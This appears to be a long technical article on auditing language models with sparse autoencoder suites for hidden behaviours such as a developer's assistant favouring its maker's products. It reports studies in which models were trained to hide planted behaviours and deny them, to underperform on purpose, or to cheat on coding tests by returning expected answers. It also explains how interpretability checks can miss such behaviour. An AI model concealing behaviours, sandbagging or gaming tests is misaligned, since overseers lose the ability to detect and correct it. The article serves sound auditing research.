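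The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained it not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which also penalised examples in which the model revealed the behaviour.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of the 56 models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers tested 13 configurations and ran the agent 16 times per model in each, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

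The SAE tool gave the agent a fixed list of features, and the agent could not choose the prompts used to produce it. To make the list, the researchers ran each model on 50 generic prompts, recorded activations at layer 50 and took the 50 strongest features at each token, with Goodfire's labels. A language model then removed features that concerned only low-level matters such as syntax, and dropped any token whose remaining features had no common theme.

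With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It uses a helper model to write many openings of ordinary text, which the model under investigation continues outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. SAEs brought "little benefit on any target model type".

The 58 per cent comes largely from the models trained on documents, which may be especially prone to reproducing their training text when asked to continue a passage. On the models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. So AuditBench does not show that black-box tools would find most hidden behaviours in real assistants.

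The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not retrain it on the 56 altered models. If planting a behaviour made a model use a new direction, the dictionary would have no feature for it. Auditors face the same problem when they apply a suite to a customised version of the model it was made for, rather than to that exact model. The generic prompts were another disadvantage, since they might never activate a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations.

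The SAE clearly helped with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE's list, which included features about AI governance and criticism of government systems. The labels led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Two of the black-box tools did better still, with the agent succeeding in 15 of 16 runs with each.

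In another case, the SAE produced a useful clue that the agent didn't follow up. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried the kind of problem the model cheated on. Sheshadri and colleagues note in a summary of the work that an agent has to pick the relevant features out of a long list without knowing what to look for.

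Goodfire, which made the suite, has no stated tie to Meta, so a conflict of interest can't explain these results. An auditor who borrows a suite from the model's developer faces the same difficulties and may also doubt the developer's motives.

### Other audits with released suites

Cywiński and colleagues got better results when they knew roughly what they were looking for. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to keep a secret word or to act on knowledge of the user's gender, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B to follow a hidden instruction written in code. All of the models denied or withheld the secret when asked. The researchers analyzed the Gemma models with Gemma Scope and the Llama model with Goodfire's SAE. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret from a conversation, with or without information from the SAE.

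This table gives the results on ordinary questions. The first two columns are percentages of correct guesses, and the third is a similarity score out of 100.

| Information for the guessing model | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42.1 | 51.8 | 23.7 |
| Conversation and feature labels | 62.4 | 85.4 | 19.9 |
| Conversation and words closest to the features | 84.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
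| Conversation and feature labels from the model without the secret | 19.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 |

Gemma Scope's labels helped most in the gender test, where they raised the accuracy of the guesses from chance to 85.4 per cent. Labels read from the original model did not help (last row), which confirms that the information came from the altered model. But the researchers had a good idea of where to look. They read the features at first-person pronouns such as "my", where they expected the model to represent the user's gender, and they told the guessing model that the secret was a gender.

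The third row replaces labels with the words whose vectors in the model are most similar to each feature's direction. These words were more useful than labels for the secret word and the hidden instruction, but much less useful for gender. An auditor could use both, because the words take little computation and do not depend on whoever wrote the labels.

When the questions asked for the secret directly, Gemma Scope's labels still raised the accuracy of the gender guesses to 87 per cent, but the accuracy of the secret-word guesses stayed at about 1 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally. Simple black-box methods mostly worked better. For example, when the researchers wrote the start of the audited model's answer, the guessing model identified the gender 95 per cent of the time.

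Szablewski and colleagues planted behaviours even closer to the phone example. They trained versions of Gemma 3 1B to prefer Italian dishes in conversations about food, and others to bring up submarines in conversations about the military. They then used Gemma Scope 2 to find the features that had become more active than in the original model, and had a language model that had been told the planted behaviour judge which of those features' labels were relevant. To estimate how many labels would seem relevant by chance, they also scored the food models for submarines and the submarine models for food.

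On 50 generic prompts, only one of the 12 altered models scored above chance. It was a submarine model, with 6.2 per cent relevant features against a threshold of 5.7. The best Italian-food model had 7.0 per cent, below its threshold of 7.5. All five submarine models scored above chance on military prompts, but only one of the seven food models did so on food prompts, and only on one of two measures. The test used a single small dictionary on a very small model, so a larger suite might do better.

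The comparison with the original model was important. When Szablewski and colleagues looked at the strongest features without that comparison, the original Gemma, which had no planted behaviour, also scored above chance on prompts about the relevant topic. An auditor using this method could therefore have wrongly suspected it. Auditors of a released assistant seldom have a second version that is identical except for the favouritism.

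Planted behaviours may also be easier to see than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines unexpected behaviours in an unaltered Gemma 3 27B. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

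The researchers collected 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge each claim from the conversation alone or from the conversation with Gemma Scope 2 features and Neuronpedia's labels. The features did not help Opus rank true claims above false ones. Its score changed by −0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The conclusion was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the instructions. So the limited ability of AuditBench's small agent is probably not the only reason that SAEs helped so little there.

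Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted behaviour often activates a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an auditor can look for, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the feature labels mostly repeat what the auditor can already read. Suppose a user asks for a recommendation among three phones, including one made by the assistant's developer. Features for all three brands will probably be active whether or not the assistant favours the developer's phone, and a list of active features doesn't show which of them influenced the recommendation.

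Their test did not let Opus change the prompt or the activations, because that would have given away the answer. Auditors with an open-weight model can change both.

### Confirming an active feature

An auditor might find a feature labelled "promotion of the developer's products" that is active when the assistant recommends a phone. The label may be wrong, and the feature may not affect the recommendation, but the auditor can check both without help from the suite's maker.

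The simplest check is to give the assistant new inputs that describe the same phones with the brand names swapped. Suppose, for illustration, that it recommends a phone in 70 of 100 answers when the phone carries the developer's name and in 40 of 100 when the same phone carries a rival's. The auditor can then conclude that the assistant favours the developer's brand. The feature suggested the test, but the finding does not depend on the suite.

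The second check changes the feature inside the model. The auditor can suppress the feature by subtracting its contribution, as in the earlier toy example, or amplify it by an amount $\alpha$ along its direction $d_i$:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

If suppression reduces the 70 recommendations to about 40 and doesn't change unrelated answers, the feature probably causes much of the favouritism. The auditor should also make changes of the same size in random directions, because any large enough change can disturb a model's answers.

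Amplifying a feature gives weaker evidence than suppressing it. A model that praises a phone when someone amplifies a "praise" direction may never do so without that intervention. Suppression starts from the feature's strength in normal use, so it is closer to the auditor's question. But finding that suppression has no effect doesn't clear the assistant, because other features may carry the same preference.

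In a summary of their study, Karvonen and colleagues call causal claims based on such tools "suggestive evidence" that researchers should ideally check by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that designing a change that isolates the suspected cause is often hard. Swapping brand names is one of the easier cases, though the auditor would still need to rule out ordinary knowledge about the brands as the cause, such as one company's better record on repairs.

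These checks don't depend on who made the dictionary. The direction is a list of numbers, and the auditor observes its effect on the assistant's own weights. If the developer supplied a useless or misleading direction, the checks would fail.

The auditor should decide on the checks before browsing the features in detail, because some of the thousands of features will usually fit a suspicion. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a related warning. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. The researchers used SAEs only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. The results looked promising, but the researchers say they are not strong evidence that SAEs would have helped the second team win.

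### When no such feature turns up

If the auditor finds no relevant feature, there is no direction to suppress and no obvious next test. The result supports only a narrow statement, such as "On these 200 shopping prompts, none of the 50 highest-ranked features at layer 20 had a label related to favouring the developer." To conclude that the assistant is impartial, the auditor also needs to know how likely the search was to detect partiality if it existed.

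A search of the dictionary will find a model's preference only if three conditions hold. The prompts must bring out the preference at the layer the auditor reads. The dictionary must have a usable feature for it, which can be missing even when the dictionary's maker acted in good faith. And the feature must rank high enough, with a clear enough label, for the auditor to notice it. If the chances of meeting these conditions were 90, 80 and 70 per cent, the search would succeed only about half the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50).

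Bayes' theorem converts such a figure into a conclusion. Let $p$ be the probability of hidden favouritism before the reading and $s$ the chance that the suite would reveal it. If impartial assistants never cause a false alarm, the probability of favouritism after a clean reading is

$$P(\text{favouritism} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 assistants (5 per cent) have a hidden favouritism. The table shows how many of those 500 would still pass. All the inputs are illustrative rather than estimates for a real suite.

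| Chance that the suite reveals favouritism | Partial assistants with a clean reading | All assistants with a clean reading | Probability of favouritism after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9,550 | 0.5% |
| 45% | 275 | 9,775 | 2.8% |
| 30% | 350 | 9,850 | 3.6% |
| 0% | 500 | 10,000 | 5.0% |

If an audit has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a problem that is present, a clean result is strong reassurance, since it cuts the probability of the problem to about a tenth of what it was. If the chance of detection is only 30 per cent, a clean result lowers that probability by less than a third.

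The 45 per cent row is for an auditor who doubts the developer. This auditor believes that the suite would normally reveal 90 per cent of cases, but thinks there is an even chance that a developer with something to hide would have kept the feature out. That halves the detection rate to 45 per cent. After a clean reading, the probability that the assistant is partial is then 2.8 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. The doubt applies only to partial assistants, because an innocent developer has no such feature to remove.

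Poor coverage can weaken a clean reading more than distrust of the suite's maker does. In this example, a clean reading is weaker evidence when it comes from a fully trusted maker's suite that reveals only 30 per cent of cases than when it comes from a half-suspected maker's suite that reveals 90 per cent. So an independent maker isn't enough to make a clean reading persuasive.

Assuming no false alarms is reasonable only if the auditor confirms every suspicious feature on the model. If a suspicious label counted as a finding by itself, and a fifth of impartial assistants had one, the 90 per cent suite would flag 450 partial assistants and 1,900 impartial ones, so only 19 per cent of the flagged assistants would be partial.

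The auditor also has to choose $p$ and $s$ in light of the rest of the audit. If the brand-swapping test has already shown no difference, the starting probability should be lower than it was before that test. The relevant $s$ is then the chance of revealing favouritism that the test missed. This could be much lower than the overall figure, because a preference that rarely appears in answers may also rarely be active inside the model. Makers' published quality figures don't include this number. Researchers can estimate it by testing a suite on models with planted behaviours, but AuditBench and later studies suggest that the estimate may not carry over to natural ones.

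### Labels that lead the auditor away

This contrast between active and absent features may be too simple. A feature for favouritism might be active on every shopping prompt but be labelled something like "product descriptions". The auditor would see nothing suspicious in the label and never run the test that would have confirmed the favouritism.

The objection is right about the danger. A feature with a misleading label is effectively missing for the auditor, so $s$ has to include the chance of noticing a feature that is present. The evidence that irrelevant labels do harm is fairly strong. When Cywiński and colleagues gave the guessing model labels from a Gemma without the secret word, its success rate fell from 42.1 to 19.0 per cent, lower than it would have been with no labels. The guessing model was small, but Karvonen and colleagues also found cases where their tools' output misled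 Claude Opus 4.8.

A misleading label can also waste effort by drawing attention to a harmless feature. The tests on the model would eventually show that the feature is harmless, but an auditor with only a week may not get to the feature that matters.

The auditor can reduce this dependence by choosing features without reading their labels. One way is to run each shopping request twice, first with the developer's name on the phone and then with a rival's, and rank the features by how much their activation changes. Some of the top features will only detect the brand names. The auditor can read the texts that activate the others, suppress each of those features in turn, and see whether the recommendations change. This would catch the feature labelled "product descriptions" if it is more active for the developer's phone, but it can't catch a preference for which the dictionary has no feature.

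## How a dictionary made in good faith can mislead

A dictionary can lack a feature for favouritism even if its maker was honest. SAE training minimises the average reconstruction error, and a preference that rarely comes up contributes almost nothing to that average.

### Concepts that are rare in the training text

Suppose a concept is present on a share $p$ of the training tokens, and leaving it out adds $c^2$ to the squared error each time. Giving the concept its own feature removes that error but adds the penalty $\lambda$ for one more active feature, so the average loss falls by about

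$$p\,(c^2 - \lambda)$$

If product reviews account for one token in a thousand and favouritism towards the maker for one in ten million, a feature for product reviews lowers the loss 10,000 times as much, other things being equal. Since the number of features is limited, most of them represent common concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a collection of artificial data for testing SAEs, describes the same imbalance, in which very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

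A concept that occurs on one token in ten million would also appear only about 50 times in Qwen-Scope's training text, and 400 to 1,600 times in the text for each SAE in the first Gemma Scope. Text length can matter too. He and colleagues cut every document to 1,024 tokens when training Llama Scope, so an auditor who uses it on the later turns of a long conversation is applying the SAEs to longer contexts than they were trained on.

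In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of rarity using artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The researchers trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct number of features and the correct L0. All four left about 29 per cent of the variance unexplained. But three, including the JumpReLU type that Google uses, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all of them common. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, recovered 43 per cent.

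When all the directions were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them but one of the other types found only 3 of the 3,200, so rarity was not the only cause of the misses. The artificial directions also occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so these percentages are not estimates for a released suite. But they show that an SAE can reconstruct most of the variance while missing most of the true features.

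More training text helps, but the usual quality figures don't show how much is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. With Gemma 2 2B, 5 million tokens gave reconstructions nearly as good as 500 million did, but the features took much longer to settle. After 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE when paired one-to-one. After 50 million, 29 per cent did.

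### Dictionaries that are too small or too large

A small dictionary may have a single feature for consumer electronics where a larger one has a feature for each brand. This is called feature splitting. Only the larger dictionary would let the auditor compare how the model treats the maker's phone and a rival's. Llama Scope (He et al.) studies the geometry of its features and concludes that splitting also reveals new features.

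Larger dictionaries are prone to a problem called absorption. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) explains it using features for India and Asia. A text about India is also about Asia, so both features should be active. But each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss. If the India feature's direction already includes the part that stands for Asia, the Asia feature can stay at zero, which lowers the loss by $\lambda$ without worsening the reconstruction. The Asia feature might then be active on texts about Japan and Thailand but not on texts about India.

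In the same way, a feature labelled "the maker's products" could be inactive on prompts about the maker's phone because a narrower feature has absorbed that case. An auditor who looked only at the general feature would see no activation on those prompts, and suppressing it would have no effect because it is already at zero.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how often it is active on new texts that closely resemble the ones known to activate it. In Gemma Scope's dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 92 to 94 per cent with 65,000 features but 85 to 87 per cent with a million. Absorption may be part of the reason, and Ghosh and colleagues found that adding training data did not systematically reduce it.

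Offering dictionaries in several sizes, as both Gemma Scope suites do, is useful because an auditor can look for broad concepts in a small dictionary and specific ones in a large dictionary. The largest is not necessarily the best for everything.

### SAEs used on a different version of the model

Companies often customise or compress open-weight models, but the released SAE suites cover only the originals. An auditor can usually still run an original model's SAE on a modified version, because the activations have the same number of entries.

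Most of the evidence suggests that SAEs trained on a base model also work on its instruction-tuned version. Google DeepMind found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B added almost the same loss to the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version did. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which refines many tokens together instead of writing them one after another. SAEs from the base version worked well in the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested. At the deepest of these, layer 27, their effect on the model's predictions differed clearly from that of SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version. If a developer added a preference during instruction tuning, base-model SAEs might be least reliable in the late layers.

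Researchers have also tested SAEs on pruned models, in which many weights have been set to zero to reduce the compute needed to run the model. Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Overall, SAEs trained on the original models did only slightly worse than new ones trained on the pruned models. On one measure of how well the reconstruction preserves Gemma's predictions, the original SAE did better, scoring 0.852 against 0.824.

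In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned Gemma models in two ways and tested Google's SAEs on them. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how strong each weight's input usually is. The table shows their results for Gemma 3 1B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 64 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

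| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Perplexity | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 1.1% |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 822 | 1.6% |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 34,020 | 2.4% |
| Magnitude, 30% removed | 333 | 2.4% |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | over 1,000,000 | 7.7% |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs can still be used on a model pruned with Wanda, at least up to moderate levels of pruning. But the SAE left only 2.4 per cent of the variance unexplained even in a model with a perplexity of 34,020, which is useless for writing text. Low unexplained variance is therefore weak evidence that the features still play the same role in a modified model.

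They also trained their own SAEs before and after pruning and checked which features reappeared. With 30 per cent magnitude pruning of Gemma 3 1B, 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15 per cent of the most common fifth. For an auditor looking for a rare preference, this may be less reassuring than it seems, because the two SAEs appear to have shared a seed. Training changes rare features less often, so some may have matched only because they had stayed close to the same starting direction.

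Fine-tuning could also make a model use a direction that the original never used. Suppose the new direction accounts for 20 per cent of the variance where it is active, but is active on only one token in 10,000. An SAE that missed it completely would leave only 0.002 percentage points more variance unexplained on average. In practice, fine-tuning often seems to reuse existing directions. For example, Cywiński and colleagues could read the user's gender from their fine-tuned Gemma models using SAEs made for the original model. But the auditor can't tell from good average scores whether fine-tuning also reused existing directions in the assistant under audit.

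### What the reconstruction leaves out

The part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, $x - \hat{x}$, has no feature and no label. This error can be large even in an unmodified model. The Gemma Scope SAE that Borobia and colleagues used left 26.7 per cent of the variance in the original Gemma 2 2B unexplained.

The much lower figure for Gemma 3 1B, 1.1 per cent, doesn't necessarily mean that its SAE captures more concepts. If a few entries of the activation vary much more than the others, an SAE can get a low figure by reconstructing those few well. Borobia and colleagues trained their own SAEs on activations rescaled so that every entry varied equally. These SAEs left 36.7 per cent unexplained in Gemma 3 1B, even though they used 64 active features per token and Google's used about 11. Their small training set of 1.5 million tokens may explain some of the difference.

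An SAE can also lose part of a preference when its reconstruction error is very small. The toy SAE from the first section rebuilt the activation (1.3, 2.2, 0.7) as (1.2, 2.2, 0.8), which left only 1 per cent of the variance unexplained. Suppose that later layers of the model read favouritism from the direction (0.71, 0, −0.71). The strength in that direction is about 0.42 for the real activation and about 0.28 for the reconstruction, so the SAE has lost a third of the signal. The remaining two thirds comes from the features for the maker's products and buying advice, and neither feature's label mentions favouritism.

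The residue also affects the suppression test, because it stays in place when the auditor subtracts a feature's contribution from the real activation. The assistant could therefore go on favouring its maker even after the auditor has suppressed every suspicious feature. The auditor would have no warning that the features did not fully explain the favouritism unless brand swapping had already revealed it.

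### Label scores and silent features

An auditor might use label scores to decide which features to trust. To find out how stable these scores are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. Their measure of reliability was

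$$\frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within a feature}}$$

A value of 1 means a feature gets the same score every time, and a value near 0 means differences in scores come almost entirely from the procedure. Of the four scoring methods the researchers tried, the most stable was the one closest to Google's, in which a model uses the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. This table gives its reliability.

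| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of activating texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Rewording the labels made little difference with this method. But with three of the four methods, including this one, the ten best features from one random sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

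The low reliability may be because some features really are easier to describe in one collection of texts than in another, or because all the features are about equally good. The average scores barely changed, so a suite's published average may well be repeatable. But auditors should not discard individual features because of a low label score, since another random sample might have given them a high one.

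SAEs with high label scores do not always reconstruct activations accurately. When Ghosh and colleagues chose training activations for their variety instead of at random, label scores rose in 79 per cent of comparisons, but reconstruction generally got worse. In several settings, SAEs trained on less data also got higher label scores.

Even a good label may not show when a feature fails to activate. Tian and colleagues tested this on a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 per cent) activated on at most half of their new texts, and 23 of those 82 activated on at most a fifth.

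The new texts seem to have been a fair test. People compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate the feature with real activating texts, and rated 79 per cent of the 62 indistinguishable. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of texts that did activate the feature. When the researchers also showed the writing model the feature's label, its texts activated the feature less often. They think this is because automatic labels are sometimes too general.

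Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features, but only 2,061 qualified for this test. The rest were either too rare or inactive on shortened versions of their own texts, so the results provide little evidence about rare features such as one for favouritism.

Low sensitivity matters more when a feature's failures are systematic than when they are random. If a feature is active on a random half of the relevant texts, the chance that it is inactive on all of 20 shopping prompts is about one in a million. But absorption can make a feature inactive on every prompt about phones, and more phone prompts would not help, so the auditor should also ask about the maker's laptops, headphones and other products.

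### Partly random dictionaries with good scores

If standard tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's real features, a dictionary of random directions should score poorly on them. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by training SAEs with some parts fixed at or near random values.

In one version, the feature directions were random and fixed, and training could change only which texts activated each feature and how strongly. In a second, training could also adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. Training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder in that version. All the SAEs learned from the same 500 million tokens.

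The table gives average results from three runs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 features and an L0 of 160. The classification test measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test checks whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example by changing the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak remains French.

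| SAE | Unexplained variance | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 14.8% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 43.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random directions | 21.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 52.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores were close too, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with nearly random directions. The partly random SAEs even had features for abstract ideas, including one labelled "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

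Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. No single baseline came close on every test. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of unexplained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of classification and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

Training could also change the "nearly random" directions considerably. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of up to about 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to about 0.3. But when the researchers did this, the classification score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73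 to 0.68. So the SAEs did fairly well on these tests even when training could change their directions very little.

Later work suggests that the tests are part of the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the classification test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE and calculated that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the table is smaller than that. On artificial data, better SAEs did tend to score higher on the test. But almost all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 at recognising single features, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two other standard tests did worse, and one ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

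Trained SAEs can also clearly beat random ones on other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics and programming. A trained SAE was significantly better than a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. This is strong evidence that training finds useful structure. However, the random dictionary had an untrained encoder, so it was probably easier to beat than most of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines.

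Training time may also matter. Liu found in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* that reconstruction stops improving long before SAEs trained with different seeds agree on their features. In one small model, agreement eventually reached 2.44 times the level expected from random dictionaries.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomized the language model's weights instead of the SAE's. In many settings, SAEs trained on these random models got label and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models, even though the random models had learned nothing. Readable features may therefore partly reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

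Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results mean that an auditor cannot infer from good published scores that a dictionary's features are the units the model itself uses. The suppression test can still show that a feature's direction affects the recommendations, but not that the model has a concept of favouring its maker.

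### Which errors an auditor's own SAE would share

Auditors can avoid the problems of using an SAE made for another purpose by training their own. They can use the exact assistant under audit, including any customisation, and choose the layer and dictionary size. They can also train on shopping conversations, where the relevant concepts are more common, which increases $p$ in the formula above. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar method, in which researchers use search tools to collect text on one subject so that its rare concepts are well represented.

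Absorption, the residue and the weakness of the standard tests come with the method, so they would affect the auditor's own SAE too. Unreliable labels would too, but auditors can deal with some of the labelling problems without training anything, by relabelling the borrowed features using their own texts and a labelling model of their choice.

An auditor's own SAE could also be worse than the developer's if it gets much less training, and the results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this could be true even if its reconstructions are good. So if the auditor's SAE also has no feature for favouring the maker, the cause may be too little training or an error that both SAEs share.

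## The developer's interests and the auditor's independence

A developer can influence what a suite reveals without falsifying anything, because building one involves many decisions with no single right answer. Even training done in good faith leaves gaps in a dictionary, and some of those gaps may happen to suit the developer. An auditor can't tell from the files whether a gap was accidental.

### Choices that don't require falsification

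| Choice | What an interested developer might prefer | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Base models or older ones, instead of the assistant that customers use | Which models have no SAEs |
| Layers | Layers where a sensitive preference is faint | Which layers have no SAEs, but not what SAEs there would show |
| Training text | Text that seldom touches on sensitive subjects | Very little, if the text is private |
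| Labels | Broad, neutral wording | A poor label, after reading the texts that activate the feature |
| Scores | Averages, and the measures on which the suite does well | A missing measure, but not a discarded training run |
| Release date | After the model has stopped mattering commercially | The date, but not the reason for it |

Most of these preferences also have an innocent explanation. For example, Google may have covered only three layers of Gemma 2 27B because SAEs for a model that size are expensive to train. Whatever the reason, the auditor can't use the suite to examine the other layers. The motive still affects how likely the gap is to hide a problem. Suppose a model has 40 layers, its favouritism is readable at 10 of them, and the suite covers three. If the developer picked the three without regard to the favouritism, the chance that all of them miss it is about 41 per cent (30/40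 × 29/39 × 28/38). If the developer knew which layers those 10 were and wanted to avoid them, the chance could be 100 per cent.

The training text is the hardest choice to check. Nobody outside Google or Alibaba could tell if their private text contained unusually few product reviews. An auditor can test the finished dictionary on shopping conversations, but a poor result would not show whether the developer had chosen the text to cause it.

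Individual labels are easier to check. A bland label can be a defensible description of a revealing feature, and anyone who reads the texts that activate the feature can see what the label leaves out. But they would first have to pick that feature from among many thousands.

A developer can also train several versions of an SAE, publish the one with the best scores and never mention the others. This is common in machine learning and usually harmless. But an SAE's features depend on its random seed, so the developer's choice of version affects which features the public sees.

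A suite released with its model lets auditors examine the model while customers are still deciding whether to use it, but findings from a suite released a year later may concern a product the developer has already replaced. The easiest choice for the developer is to publish no suite, which would attract no attention because so few developers publish one.

### No documented case of a falsified suite

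There is no publicly documented case of a developer falsifying an SAE suite, or leaving features out of one to protect itself. The closest example is the filtering in Goodfire's Llama 3 preview, but Goodfire disclosed it and is not Llama's developer.

This is only mildly reassuring. There are few developer-made suites, and a deliberate omission would look like the ordinary gaps that every dictionary has.

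Companies have reportedly interfered with other transparency tools. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation of the Meta Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to the paper's summary of the investigation, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, which left the regulators with too favourable an impression of the platform.

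When auditors download a suite, the developer can't see what they search for or change their copy of the files. Auditors who use a website or API that the developer runs don't have these protections.

Whoever trains a model can distort explanations of it. One principle in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) is that developers should not misuse interpretability techniques in this way.

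### Reasons to trust the developer

The developer is often best placed to make a good suite. It knows the model's quirks and has the original training data, whereas Llama Scope, made by an outside group in Shanghai, used a public text collection. An independent suite can therefore be trained on text that matches the model less closely.

Publishing a suite also lets many people use it, and some, including Tian and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues, have reported unflattering results for Google's suites. But researchers mostly study averages or small samples of the features, so they could easily fail to notice that a suite lacks a feature about the developer's products. They can also miss facts about a suite as a whole, such as the shared seed in the first Gemma Scope.

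Researchers publish the suites under their own names, so a proven deception would damage their careers. It would probably also cost the company more than it could earn from slightly biased shopping advice. These are strong reasons to doubt that a suite has been falsified, but weaker reasons to doubt selective release, because outsiders would struggle to prove it and the researchers may not decide what the company publishes or when.

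These are good reasons to believe that the existing suites are honest work, but weaker reasons to believe that a suite is complete on subjects where its developer has something to lose.

### Features that the developer has trained on

Even a complete and honest dictionary can become less useful to an auditor if the developer uses its features to train the model. *Qwen-Scope*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, demonstrates several ways to train a model with such features.

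One of them addresses unexpected code-switching, a fault in which a model answering in one language suddenly uses another. The team looked for features that are much more active on Chinese text than on text in other languages. The raw scores of these features rose in the tokens just before an unwanted switch to Chinese, and subtracting the features' directions at that point made switches less common. Subtracting the direction of an irrelevant language had almost no effect.

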